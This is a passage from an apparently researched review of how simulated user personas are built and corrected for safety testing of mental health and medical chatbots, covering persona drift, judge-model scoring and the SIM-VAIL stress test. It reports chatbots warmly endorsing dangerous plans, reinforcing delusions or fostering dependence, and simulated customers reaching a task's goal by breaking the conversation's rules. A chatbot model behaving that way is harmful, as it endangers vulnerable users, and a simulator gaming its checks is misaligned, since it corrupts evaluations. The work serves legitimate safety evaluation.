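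The simplest correction repeated the whole card. Another told the simulator, in two sentences, to remember the persona and reflect its characteristics naturally. For the most elaborate one, a separate model wrote a new instruction each time. That model received the card, the last four messages and a table of the judges' initial and current ratings for each symptom. If the student no longer seemed restless, for example, the instruction might tell the simulator to show restlessness in the situation under discussion. Each correction went to the simulator as a message before its next reply and was then removed.

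On the fixed schedule, corrections came after turns 8, 16 and 24. On the triggered schedule, they came whenever the score, from the second rating on, differed from its first value by about 4.3 points or more. The researchers tested the card and the short reminder on both schedules, but the specific instruction only on the triggered one. With an uncorrected control group, this made six groups of 200 conversations, spread evenly over four models and the two levels of symptoms.

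### No correction stopped the drift

| Correction | Timing | First score | Last score | Reduction in the rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Whole card | Fixed | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Whole card | Triggered | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Short reminder | Fixed | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Short reminder | Triggered | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Specific instruction | Triggered | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

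The percentages describe only the period after the second rating, because no correction could take effect before then. In that period, the control group lost 2.39 points per rating and the group with specific instructions lost 0.32. Over the whole conversation, the control group lost 19.9 points and the instructed group lost 7.7, which is 61% less. Based on the published rates, the instructed group lost about 6 of those 7.7 points before the first correction. Testers might therefore gain more by starting to repeat the card in the first few exchanges than by improving the wording of later corrections.

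The effect of a correction also wears off quickly. On the fixed schedule, the average score rose by 0.8 points between ratings when the simulator had just received the card again, and fell by 5.2 points otherwise. The second figure includes the steep early fall, which exaggerates the contrast. The final scores make the fixed schedule look more effective than it was, because the last correction came just before the last rating. In a separate set of runs, repeating the card five times instead of three made the scores somewhat steadier but left the final score almost the same.

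Triggered timing had no overall advantage over the fixed schedule. It also needed more corrections, with a median of four repetitions of the card or five short reminders per conversation, compared with three on the fixed schedule. Leins and colleagues suggest that triggered corrections come only after drift has occurred, whereas scheduled ones can come before it builds up. Repeating the card worked slightly better than the short reminder, which had no statistically significant benefit for students with moderate symptoms. A tester who can't rate every segment could therefore reasonably repeat the whole card at fixed intervals.

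### Does the 87% reflect a more realistic persona?

The model that wrote the specific instructions had seen the 18 items used for the final score, along with ratings from the same judges. The instructions could therefore raise the score on those items, but the higher score would not indicate how well the persona was maintained. Leins and colleagues acknowledge this problem. In addition, a single model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, wrote the instructions, played the friend, served as one of the four judges and played a quarter of the students.

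Suppose the rating for fidgeting has dropped, and the instruction tells the simulator to show fidgeting. The student then mentions getting up three times since the chat began. This changes the text that a chatbot under test would see. But if every correction revives whichever symptoms have faded most, the student may end up mentioning one diagnostic criterion after another in a way that no real student would. Simulated patients already report too many symptoms on questionnaires, and this method could make them do the same in conversation.

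The instruction also uses the ratings from the first four turns as its target, rather than the card or data from real students. If the simulator exaggerated in its opening messages, the correction would preserve the exaggeration.

A simple check would be to hide half of the items from the model that writes the instructions, then score the conversation on both halves. If the hidden symptoms stayed as stable as the ones the model could see, the method would be preserving more than the symptoms it was coaching. To test whether the persona had become more realistic, clinicians who treat ADHD should rate segments from all the groups in random order, without knowing which correction each had received. They should use a different ADHD scale, rate realism separately, and also rate segments from real students with ADHD. The real segments would show how noticeable the symptoms should be by turn 28,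 which might be well below the simulators' first scores.

### Training a simulator to stay consistent

Instructions to stay in character had not stopped simulated patients from being "cured" within a few turns, so Abdulhai and colleagues trained the model itself. They used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce the kind of text that earns a high reward.

The model, a small Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, played therapy patients, students and people making small talk. A larger Llama model judged whether each message was consistent with the persona card, and this judgement was the reward. The researchers also checked whether messages contradicted each other and how the model answered questions about the persona, but they used neither measure for training in the main experiment.

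The paper reports that training with a reward reduced inconsistency by over 55%. For simulated patients, the share of messages consistent with the card rose from 66% to 90%, so the inconsistent share fell by 72%. Training slowed drift but did not eliminate it. Before training, consistency fell from 74% in conversations of 10 messages to 57% in conversations of 60. After training, it fell from 95% to 88%. Training the model to imitate the example conversations, without a reward, lowered the patients' consistency to 56%.

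These results have the same weakness as the 87% figure, because one judge model supplied both the reward and the final score. The new conversations also reused existing personas, so they don't show how the trained simulator would handle an unfamiliar one.

Thirty people recruited online rated excerpts for consistency, and they were not required to have clinical training. The judge model agreed with them 88% of the time on whether a patient's message fitted the card. But the raters agreed with one another on only 75% of the mental health excerpts, with a kappa of 0.26, so their ratings are a weak standard for checking the judge. Their overall agreement is also unclear, because the paper's text gives an average kappa of 0.06 and its table gives 0.30. The raters also saw ten excerpts from trained patients. Abdulhai and colleagues write that the human ratings confirm the improvement, but they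 give no separate scores for these excerpts.

One example from the paper shows how a reward for consistency can go wrong. Henry, a construction manager, hides his frustration behind jokes and thinks talking about feelings is a waste of time. His therapist keeps asking gentle questions, and in his fifth reply he admits he is afraid people will see that he is less composed than he pretends to be. Many therapists would be pleased with this reply, but the judge model marked it as inconsistent because Henry is not supposed to express his emotions. A simulator trained on such judgements learns never to open up, however good the therapist is.

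Abdulhai and colleagues accept that their method may penalise justified changes. GPT-4o mini assessed ten conversations of each kind after training and gave the patients 40% for adaptivity, the students 75% and the people making small talk 72%. There is no score from before training, so training may not have caused the patients' low score.

### Telling the simulator who said what

Luo and Laban address the narrower problem of echoing, in which a simulated client starts to behave like the adviser. Chat models learn from conversations in which each message is labelled as the user's or the assistant's. Luo and Laban suggest that a model playing the client mixes up the speakers when these labels don't match its role. If it treats the adviser's messages as its own, it will continue in the adviser's voice.

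Their system, SPASM, stores every message with its speaker's name. Before a model replies, a program gives it a copy of the history with the model's own messages labelled "self" and the other speaker's labelled "partner". The words and their order stay the same. For example, a client's complaint about debt is labelled "self" in the client's copy and "partner" in the adviser's.

Human annotators found no echoing after this change. A judge model still flagged 3–24% of the new conversations, so a tester relying on it alone would have concluded that echoing persisted. Drift in the personas' answers about their values, coping and motivation also fell significantly in eight of nine comparisons, by 0.11 to 0.75 standard deviations. The echoing result is stronger evidence, because such self-reports can stay steady while symptoms fade from the conversation.

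This method takes little computation and doesn't hold the persona's mood fixed, so testers have little reason not to use it. But the adviser in these experiments had instructions to chat casually and not to sound supportive or therapeutic. A mental health chatbot gives the simulator far more comfort and advice to copy, so testers should still check for echoing.

Researchers should also check stability separately with each chatbot. When GPT-4o mini played clients talking to another copy of itself, each conversation's closest match in the collection came from the same persona 96% of the time, compared with 50% when the partner was DeepSeek-V3.2. Some of the difference may come from the subjects the partner raised, but two chatbots tested with the same persona card may still not talk to equally recognisable versions of the persona.

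### What a fixed persona hides

Most corrections push against any change in the persona, whether it comes from drift or from something the chatbot wrote. An invented example shows the cost. Suppose a persona starts with a depression score of 20. Drift lowers the score by 1 point per exchange. A supportive chatbot lowers it by another 0.5 points and a cold one raises it by 0.5, while a neutral one has no effect. If $x_t$ is the change from the starting score after $t$ exchanges, then

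$$x_{t+1} = (1-k)\,x_t + d + e$$

where $d$ is the drift (−1), $e$ is the chatbot's effect, and $k$ is the share of the accumulated change that the correction removes each time. The table gives the scores after ten exchanges.

| Chatbot | No correction ($k = 0$) | Correction removes half ($k = 0.5$) |
|---|---|---|
| Supportive | 5 | 17 |
| Neutral | 10 | 18 |
| Cold | 15 | 19 |

The correction reduces drift, measured with the neutral chatbot, from 10 points to 2. It also reduces the difference between the supportive and cold chatbots from 10 points to 2. A tester who looked only at the corrected scores would conclude that it hardly matters how a chatbot treats a depressed person.

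The tester could instead let the persona drift, measure the drift with the neutral chatbot and subtract it. In the example, drift accounts for a fall of 10 points, so the supportive chatbot lowered the score by 5 and the cold one raised it by 5. This only works if drift and the chatbot's effect simply add up. Even then, late in the conversation every chatbot is still talking to a persona much less depressed than the card describes.

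How much stability a test needs depends on what it grades. If a judge model labels the chatbot's replies, a persona who stays hopeless for 20 exchanges is useful, because the last exchange is as demanding as the first. If the test measures whether users feel worse afterwards, a fixed persona makes every chatbot look harmless. A test of replies can also miss failures when the persona is fixed, because a dismissive reply may make a real user more desperate, and the chatbot may then handle the more desperate message even worse.

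### Fixed facts and changeable reactions

A persona's history should stay the same even if its mood changes. *PsyInterviewee* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) builds its simulator around this distinction and describes two ways a simulated patient can fail, "faithful but rigid" and "adaptive but vulnerable".

In one example, the card describes five months of low mood and six months of reduced social contact. An interviewer confuses the two and asks what has changed during "these six months of low mood". A vulnerable patient accepts the mistake and later repeats it as fact. A rigid patient keeps the two durations separate but gives the same answer about low energy whether the interviewer is pushy or kind.

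One component of PsyInterviewee checks clinical claims against the card, so neither the interviewer's suggestions nor the patient's earlier statements can add a clinical fact. If the card doesn't mention medication, for instance, the patient can't claim to take any just because the interviewer assumes it. A second component adjusts how much the patient reveals and how cooperative they are. A final check can send a draft back for rewriting, much as PACE does in *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*.

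PsyInterviewee kept to the facts better than four other simulators in 25-turn interviews based on 30 Chinese patient profiles. Two judge models gave it 3.96 and 3.11 out of 5, while the next-best simulators scored 3.47 and 2.50. Removing the component that protects the facts lowered its score for staying within the profile card from 3.57 to 1.55.

There is less evidence that the patients react realistically. Most of the improvement in adaptivity came from two of the four measures, which concern only the length of the replies. The new simulator did worse than the best of the others on continuity with the earlier conversation. No mental health expert reviewed the judges' ratings. The results support checking facts separately, but they don't establish that the patients' moods and disclosures change as real people's do.

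The same division could make corrections for drift more selective. A tester could repeat only the patient's history, recent symptoms and way of speaking instead of the whole card. The reminder would still include the patient's two weeks of bad sleep, but it wouldn't push the simulator to sound as hopeless after a helpful reply as before it.

### Changing the persona by stated rules

Some simulators specify how a persona's state should change. *TherapyProbe* (2026), a safety test for mental health chatbots, gives each of its 12 personas a level of distress, a level of trust and a readiness to disclose. Empathic replies lower distress and raise trust, while invalidating replies do the opposite. The client simulator in *Know You Before You Speak* (2026) first checks whether the counsellor's reply addresses something that motivates this client. It then updates the client's readiness to change,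 chooses an action and writes the reply.

Changes in a persona are easier to interpret when they follow rules like these than when the persona becomes cheerful for no clear reason, because a tester can see which reply caused the change, question the rule, or switch it off and rerun the test. Rules also let the persona respond to how the therapist behaves, which a fixed personality does not. Sabour and colleagues point out that a client with a standing instruction to be "resistant" will resist an empathic therapist as much as a dismissive one.

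However, the rules can also determine the result, which was already a problem with the inner-state patient model in *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support*. A plausible rule can even make a harmful reply appear helpful. Replika's typical failure was to agree warmly with a dangerous plan. If warmth always lowers distress, a persona who plans to stop eating will feel better and trust the app more after such a reply. Testers therefore need to grade the chatbot's replies separately from the persona's state.

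A single level of openness is also too crude for many patients, so PatientAct gives each memory its own trust threshold. More detailed rules take more work, though. *State-Aware Virtual Patient Simulation for Training Psychiatrists in Challenging Clinical Scenarios* (2026) observes that a simulator that uses expert-written rules may need new rules for different patients and situations.

Researchers can base the rules on data instead. *Empirically Grounded Behavioral Adaptivity for LLM-Based Virtual Patients in Psychotherapy Training* (2026) compares its patients' reactions with statistical patterns in real therapy transcripts. It also checks that disclosure builds up gradually, that skilled trainees draw out more than unskilled ones, and that the patient's words match its internal state. Without a check on the words, a program could lower a persona's trust from 0.8 to 0.2 while the model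 kept writing friendly messages. For safety tests, transcripts of people talking to chatbots would be a better source, because a cold reply from a therapist may hurt more or less than the same reply from a chatbot.

### Testing several reactions to the same reply

A tester who doesn't know how a real user would react can try several reactions. *SAFE-Teen* keeps the facts of each case fixed and runs the conversation until the chatbot reaches a chosen point, such as suggesting that the simulated teenager talk to a parent. It then copies the conversation and has the teenager agree in one copy and refuse in another. If the chatbot declines a request, the teenager may accept, ask again in different words or apply emotional pressure.

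The conversations are identical up to the point of copying, so any difference afterwards comes from the teenager's reaction or chance variation between runs. When the teenager pushed back instead of accepting a limit, the rate at which chatbots failed to keep within safe boundaries on diagnosis, medication and substance misuse rose by 10–12 percentage points. This happened with more than 80% of the chatbots when they had no special instructions about teenagers. These failures would not have appeared if the simulated teenager had always accepted the chatbot's limits.

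This design doesn't require a theory of how a teenager's mood changes, but it can't show how often real teenagers push back. A simulated teenager can refuse only help that the chatbot has offered, so a chatbot that never offers help or sets a limit is left out of the comparisons meant to test how it handles refusal. Testers therefore have to count those missing offers and limits as well.

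## Whether faults in personas change the result of a safety test

A persona can differ from real people without changing the test result. The most direct way to find out whether its faults matter is to run the same experiment with people and with simulated users, then compare the results. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) did this for medical advice in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*.

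### The same task for people and simulated participants

The study recruited 1,298 adults in the UK. Each read one or two of ten medical scenarios, written as if the symptoms were the reader's own. They chose a level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Doctors had decided the correct answers in advance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or, in the control group, whatever sources they would normally use at home.

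The researchers then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o in place of the people. They prompted it to act as a patient with no medical knowledge, to use everyday language and not to invent symptoms. It discussed each scenario ten times with each chatbot, for 300 conversations in total.

| Who answered | Right level of care | At least one relevant condition |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbots alone, with the full scenario | 56.3% | 94.9% |
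| People using a chatbot | under 44.2% | under 34.5% |
| Simulated participants using the same chatbots | 57.3% | 60.7% |

The simulated participants scored higher than the real participants, by at least 13 percentage points on care and 26 on conditions. People who used a chatbot did no better than the control group, so a developer who had run only the simulation would have badly overestimated how much the chatbots help.

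The people left out information and missed good advice. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message lacked something the chatbot needed, and the person mentioned further symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. The chatbots named a relevant condition in 66–73% of conversations, but only about a third of the conditions they suggested were right, and users had to choose among them. GPT-4o simulating a user can probably choose better than people did, because telling it that it has no medical knowledge doesn't remove the knowledge.

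A mental health test that grades only the chatbot's replies would avoid the second problem, because what the user does with the advice doesn't affect the grade. It would still have the first, because the chatbot can respond only to what the user mentions.

The simulated participants also varied far less than people. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and chatbot, they chose the right level of care either in all ten runs or in none. If each run had an independent 57% chance of success, the results of all ten would match in about one of every 250 combinations. Ten runs of one simulator are therefore more like repeated answers from one person than a sample of ten people.

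### What the regression coefficients mean

Simulated participants could be too successful overall and still identify the scenarios that people find hard. To test this, Bean and colleagues fitted a straight line for each chatbot:

$$h_s = a + b\,m_s$$

Here $m_s$ is the percentage of simulated participants who got scenario $s$ right, $h_s$ is the percentage of people who did, and $a$ and $b$ are the line's intercept and slope. If the simulation predicted human results exactly, $a$ would be 0 and $b$ would be 1. For level of care, $b$ was 0.33 with GPT-4o, 0.31 with Llama 3 and 0.20 with Command R+. A slope of 0.33 means people scored about 33 percentage points higher on a scenario that the simulated participants always got right than on one they always got wrong. For naming conditions, the slopes were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01, so the simulated scores did not predict how people would do.

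A low slope can exaggerate how badly the simulation predicts, because the slope also depends on how spread out the two sets of scores are. If simulated scores are all 0% or 100% while human scores run from 20% to 60%, even a perfect match in order gives a slope of only about 0.4. Correlations don't depend on spread, and they can be estimated from the slopes and their margins of error. If those margins are 95% intervals, like the others in the study, the correlations for level of care are about 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4. With only ten scenarios, the 0.7 could be anything from about 0.2 to 0.9. The simulation may have given some idea of which scenarios people would find harder when choosing a level of care, but it got the success rates wrong.

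This is the strongest evidence that simulated users can change a result, but it has limits. The researchers added the simulation after registering their plan for the human study, and they tested only one simulator with one prompt. The chatbots date from 2024. The human participants acted out written scenarios, and someone who really has a crushing headache may write differently. The scenarios concerned physical illness, so the gap may be a different size for depression or suicide risk.

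### Human-like style and accurate results

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found an error in the same direction in customer service. 451 people worked through 165 tasks, such as booking a flight, with an AI agent, and 31 simulators then did the same tasks with the same agent. The simulators were more cooperative than people, gave more of their details at the start and rarely pushed back when the agent made a mistake. The agent succeeded more often with the simulators than with people.

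The study also scored the simulators separately on how human they seemed and how accurately they predicted the agent's success. To measure accuracy, the researchers sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty, compared the agent's success rate with simulated users to its rate with human users at each level, and averaged the gaps. They also compared separate groups of people with one another, which gives a realistic target for the simulators.

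| User | Similarity to people in style (0–100) | Average gap in the agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Other groups of people | 87.4 | 8.1 points |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 9.6 points |
| Qwen3-235B | 60.8 | 11.7 points |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.3 | 17.2 points |
| HumanLike-7B | 35.7 | 22.0 points |

Of the 16 simulators in the main results, Qwen3-235B had the most human style. GPT-4o predicted the agent's success best, though only three simulators had a less human style. HumanLike-7B, a model trained to sound human, had the largest gap. Small differences in this table could be noise, but style was clearly a poor guide to accuracy.

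How simulators shared information may have mattered more. The four that differed most from people in how they did this all had gaps of at least 14 points. That makes sense in customer service, where the agent needs an order number and can ignore the customer's mood. A mental health chatbot also responds to tone, so an unrealistic style could affect the result more there.

### Changing how the patient talks

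Other experiments keep the medical facts fixed and change how the persona talks. They show how much this changes the test result, but not which version is closest to real patients.

Shawon and colleagues tested an antidepressant decision aid on personas with different levels of health literacy. The aid ranked the right medical concept first 12 percentage points less often for personas with middling literacy than for proficient ones, and 34 points less often for those with limited literacy. These errors carried through to its drug recommendations, which scored 0.48 for limited literacy and 0.73 for proficient literacy on a combined measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. A patient who says she takes "my morning pill" for her nerves gives the aid much less information than one who names fluoxetine and the dose.

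The 34-point difference might be larger than the difference between real patients. The cards for limited literacy combine instructions to use slang, fillers, fragments and vague quantities, and the researchers had not compared the conversations with real ones. Readers could usually identify the type of persona, but this doesn't show that the personas were realistic, because exaggeration would make them even easier to identify. The result shows that the aid handles vague language badly, but the number of patients affected depends on how vaguely real patients speak.

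*MedRoundsQA* (Mohamed, Heakl et al., 2026) turned 1,387 diagnostic cases, mostly from medical exams and a medical journal, into conversations between a chatbot acting as the doctor and a simulated patient. Each patient worked from a record with 24 fields, such as symptoms, medication and family history. The chatbots' diagnostic accuracy was 7–8 points higher when the simulated patient was medically trained than when the patient was illiterate.

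Some of that rise may have come from patients suggesting a likely diagnosis, which makes the chatbot's task easier, rather than from clearer speech. The card for the medically trained patient allows self-diagnosis, and its sample message names two possible gallbladder diseases. But the general instructions forbid patients to draw medical conclusions, so it is unclear how often patients diagnosed themselves. The experiment would better isolate the effect of clear speech if the educated patients described their symptoms precisely but never suggested a diagnosis.

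In *PersonaChatBench*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) found a gap of similar size with much newer chatbots, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. They scored health consultations by the share of important questions that the chatbot covered. All 20 chatbots scored higher with an informed patient who volunteered information than with a private, hurried patient who knew little about medicine. The average gap was 7 percentage points, and the share of the patient's history that the chatbots learned was 16 percentage points higher with the informed patient. In one case, GPT-6 Sol covered 69% of the important questions with the informed patient and 27% with the private one. A tester who used only the informed patient would have missed that weakness.

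### Changing the model that plays the patient

Mohamed and colleagues also kept the patients' instructions the same and changed only the model simulating the patients. With GPT-4o as the doctor on 100 cases, diagnostic accuracy was 30% when DeepSeek-Chat played the patient, 31% with GPT-4o and 29% with Claude. The choice of simulator therefore seems to have mattered much less than the patient's education.

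The setup left the simulators little room to differ. All three had the same record and prompt, and had to answer only from the record and say when it didn't contain the answer. A simulator playing a mental health persona has more freedom, since a card can describe someone as ashamed of her drinking without specifying when she will mention it. The sample was also small, at 100 cases. If two simulators led to different verdicts on 20 of them, the difference between their accuracy rates would be uncertain by about 9 percentage points in either direction.

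*Lost in Simulation* (2026) found a larger effect in customer-service tasks with GPT-4o as the agent. GPT-4o's success rate differed by nearly 9 points depending on whether Claude Sonnet 3.7 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the customer. Even switching between two versions of one developer's model can therefore change how well the same agent appears to perform.

Simulators that agree may share the same fault. Suppose 50% of real patients mention a key symptom without being asked, but each of three simulators mentions it 95% of the time because it is on the card. A chatbot that never asks about the symptom will look almost equally good with all three simulators but fail with half of real patients. Adding a fourth simulator with the same fault would make the tester more confident without making the estimate more accurate. In the study by Bean and colleagues, the simulated participants agreed on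 nearly every scenario, but their success rates were far from those of real people.

Mohamed and colleagues ran a more useful check by replacing the chatbots with real doctors. Three resident physicians questioned the simulated patients in 60 difficult cases and diagnosed 48% correctly, compared with 27% for five AI models. The patients' answers therefore contained enough information for a better questioner to score much higher, which makes it less likely that the chatbots scored poorly because the patients were impossible to diagnose. Testers of mental health chatbots could likewise have experienced crisis counsellors talk to the personas. If the counsellors also failed to discover a persona's suicidal thoughts, the testers should suspect the persona before blaming the chatbot.

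### Reporting the simulator's faults beside the score

PersonaChatBench separately reports how well the chatbot did the task, whether it met the needs the user expressed, and how faithfully the simulator played its persona. To measure faithfulness, a judge model checks whether the simulated user follows the card, keeps to the facts it may reveal, and responds sensibly to the conversation. In the five subject areas where the judge gave a verdict on each conversation, an average of 95.7% passed.

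Without a separate score for the simulated user's fidelity, readers can't tell whether the chatbot or the simulated user caused a failure. Faults in the simulated user can also produce false successes. *ARGUS* (2026) describes simulated customers who help an agent reach the correct final state by taking shortcuts that break the intended conversation. The false-positive rate was as high as 64.7% with one weak simulator, counting a success as false if the simulator broke the rules.

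Deng and colleagues kept the failed conversations in their main scores. Since 95.7% of conversations passed, removing the other 4.3% could change a score out of 100 by at most 4.3 points. A change that large would be an extreme case, but a smaller one could still reverse the order of the two best chatbots, whose average task scores were less than one point apart. Testers should therefore publish scores both with and without the failed conversations. Publishing only the scores without them could be misleading, because a confusing chatbot may cause the simulator to fail, and removing those conversations would hide the chatbot's worst performance.

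A simulated user passes if it is faithful to its card. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that their checks do not show that the simulated users behave like people. The main judge, GPT-6 Luna, was also one of the 20 chatbots tested.

### SIM-VAIL and its 30 users

The largest mental health test in this group uses personas designed to make the chatbot fail. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (*Nature Medicine*, August 2026) combines five vulnerabilities with six intentions to make 30 user profiles.

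| Vulnerabilities | Intentions |
|---|---|
| Depression | Have harmful beliefs confirmed |
| Psychosis | Get permission for a risky action |
| Mania | Get reassurance and avoid a problem |
| Obsessive–compulsive disorder (OCD) | Depend on the chatbot emotionally |
| Insecure attachment | Play down symptoms |
| | Glorify distress or an extreme state |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 played each profile three times with each of nine models, for a total of 810 conversations. Its instructions were to speak naturally, steer towards the intention without stating it, and plan messages likely to draw out a safety failure. It could not ask for explicit methods of self-harm or violence. Each conversation ended when Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged that the model being tested had failed or that the exchange was complete, or after ten turns.

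Claude Opus 4.5 then scored each conversation from 1 to 10 on 13 dimensions: overall concern, therapeutic quality and 11 specific risks, such as encouraging self-harm, reinforcing false beliefs and inviting dependence. One general scale of concern accounted for 62% of the variation in these scores, so they are not 13 separate findings.

Scores for concerning chatbot behaviour were highest with users who had psychosis or mania and lowest with those who had OCD. Users who glorified their condition, sought dependence or wanted support for a risky action got worse replies than those who wanted reassurance. Replies usually became more concerning as the conversation went on. The researchers argue that replies which would be kind in other settings can reinforce an illness, for example when a chatbot repeatedly reassures someone with OCD and becomes part of the compulsion.

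Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best as a chatbot, with an average concern score of 1.02, and GPT-5 came second with 3.02. Grok-4 did worst. Newer models were generally safer than older ones from the same developer, except Grok.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had also played the users, so the researchers tested it again with GPT-5 as both simulator and judge. Its score rose to 1.90. They conclude that its lead didn't come from using related models, but they report no GPT-5 rerun for the other eight chatbots. The rerun also changed the simulator and the judge together, so we can't tell which change raised the score.

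### What the 27 doctors validated

The phrase "clinically validated" in the paper's title is based largely on a study in which 27 doctors gave 488 ratings of 375 exchanges, each made up of one message from the simulated user and the chatbot's reply. Most of the doctors didn't disclose a specialty, and none of those who did listed psychiatry.

The doctors rated the realism of the users' messages at 4.15 out of 5. They knew that a model had written the messages and judged whether a real person might type them to a chatbot. Their rating supports the claim that the individual messages are plausible. But the doctors never saw a whole conversation, so the rating doesn't test whether a real person would keep steering towards the same failure for eight turns. The clinicians who rated VERA-MH's users did see whole conversations, and their main complaint was repetition, which can't be seen in a single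 message.

The doctors' safety ratings correlated at 0.49 with the judge model's and at 0.41 with each other's. The judge's ratings therefore matched the doctors' about as well as the doctors' matched each other, but the doctors did not agree closely. The ratings of a psychiatrist who read whole conversations matched the judge's much better (an intraclass correlation of 0.73). However, he was the paper's lead author and had helped write the profiles, so an independent psychiatrist would be a stronger check.

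### What the pressure adds

SIM-VAIL also included control users, who were mentally healthy adults with the same six intentions. The judge rated the chatbots' replies to them as significantly less concerning. This shows that the judge did not find fault with everything and that steering alone was not enough to produce the high scores.

The researchers conclude that the risks were specific to vulnerable users, but the control users differed in more than their mental health. The instructions in the paper's supplement give control users everyday problems, such as a difficult email or an impulsive purchase, and forbid any crisis. The user with mania considers large financial bets while hardly sleeping. A chatbot could respond differently to this user because it recognises mania or because large bets are more dangerous than the control users' problems.

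A further control would give the simulator the same depressed user without the instruction to draw out a failure. Comparing the two versions would show how much of the concern comes from the user's depression and how much from the instruction.

One of the study's experiments suggests that the pressure matters a great deal. The researchers took conversations in which a reply had scored at least 7 for concern and rewrote the user's preceding message to be less pressing, keeping the same person and style. The chatbot's new replies were much safer. The researchers also regenerated replies to the original messages, so unlucky first replies can't explain the difference. This is direct evidence that a persona's wording can change the safety score even when the vulnerability stays the same.

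A second rewrite replaced the chatbot's first seriously concerning reply with a safer one. This made the chatbot's later replies safer too, and the difference lasted for the five turns that the researchers followed, but it was small (0.41 points on the ten-point scale).

### Stress testing and real users

There is a good case for simulating users who pressure the model. The six intentions reflect what people with these conditions do. People with OCD often seek reassurance repeatedly, and someone in a manic state may well look for support for a reckless plan. Applying the same pressure to every model also allows a fair comparison.

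The resulting rates are not rates among real users. In at least 518 of the 810 conversations (64%), a reply scored 7 or more for concern. If a chatbot failed in 60% of conversations in which a vulnerable user pressed in this way and in 5% of the others, and one conversation in 20 involved such pressure, its overall failure rate would be about 8%, but the stress test would report 60%. SIM-VAIL does not measure how often real users press in this way or how the chatbots treat vulnerable users who don't. It also gives all 30 profiles equal weight, although some are surely much rarer than others. The University of Oxford, whose researchers helped lead the study, also warns against using the findings to estimate how often concerning exchanges occur in ordinary use.

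The paper is less consistent on this point. It calls its findings a "risk floor" because 30 profiles can't cover every kind of user and others might reveal further failures. That is a reasonable lower limit on the variety of failures. But the paper also refers to a "per-conversation risk floor" that matters because millions of people use chatbots. This sounds like a minimum frequency, which can't be estimated from conversations designed to produce failures.

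### Which way the error runs

Different faults in a persona push the result in different directions.

| Fault in the persona | Likely effect on the chatbot's apparent safety |
|---|---|
| Describes symptoms clearly and volunteers them | Too safe, because the chatbot doesn't have to ask |
| Accepts any advice and is easily satisfied | Too safe, because the chatbot never has to handle a refusal |
| Recovers within a few messages | Too safe late in the conversation |
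| Gives up on the chatbot sooner than real users would | Too safe, because later failures never happen |
| Presses relentlessly for one harmful answer | Too dangerous |
| Exaggerates its symptoms | Either, depending on the type of failure |

Early exits can produce absurd results. In the alcohol study, patients of the deliberately harmful counsellor had very few recorded crises, probably because they had already left.

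Exaggerated symptoms can make a chatbot look either safer or less safe in a test, because chatbots fail mainly by missing a danger or by encouraging one. A persona who announces a suicide plan in the first message makes the danger hard to miss, and many chatbots respond to such messages with a standard safety reply. Replika gave no harmful replies in the scenario about active suicidal thoughts, yet it often supported less obvious dangers such as extreme exercise. But when a persona proposes one harmful plan after another, a chatbot that tends to agree has many more chances to encourage something dangerous.

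These errors can cancel out in the total. Suppose that, with real users, a chatbot misses a hidden risk in 12% of conversations and encourages a harmful plan in another 3%. The test personas are too open about their risk and too insistent about their plans, so in the test the chatbot misses a risk in only 3% of conversations and encourages a harmful plan in 12%. The total failure rate is 15% in both cases, but the developer will spend months teaching the chatbot to resist bad plans when its main weakness is that it doesn't ask enough questions. Testers should report each type of failure separately.

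Faults in personas can also change how chatbots compare. Their order would stay the same if a persona's extra openness lowered every chatbot's failure rate by the same amount, but in SIM-VAIL the persona's effect differed between chatbots. The two Grok models were about as concerning as the others with simulated users who had OCD, but far more concerning with those who had mania. A test with only OCD personas would have shown little difference between the models, however realistic those personas were.

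### Testing both extremes

A tester who doesn't know how open or insistent real users are can run each card in two versions, one that volunteers everything and accepts advice, and one that withholds information and keeps pushing. The failure rates below are invented to show how to read the results.

| Chatbot | Easy version | Demanding version |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 8% |
| B | 15% | 40% |
| C | 1% | 30% |

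Chatbot A is safer than B with both versions of the personas, so that comparison probably doesn't depend on exactly how realistic they are. The comparison between A and C does, because C looks slightly safer than A with easy users but much more dangerous with demanding ones. The tester needs to find out how real users behave before ranking A and C.

This method only works if real users fall somewhere between the two versions. Someone who mentions suicide only in jokes may be neither open nor insistent, and tests with both versions could miss the failure that such a person would reveal. Real opening messages can also help check for this gap. If the chatbots' first replies to them are consistently worse than their first replies to either version, the two versions have left out something important.
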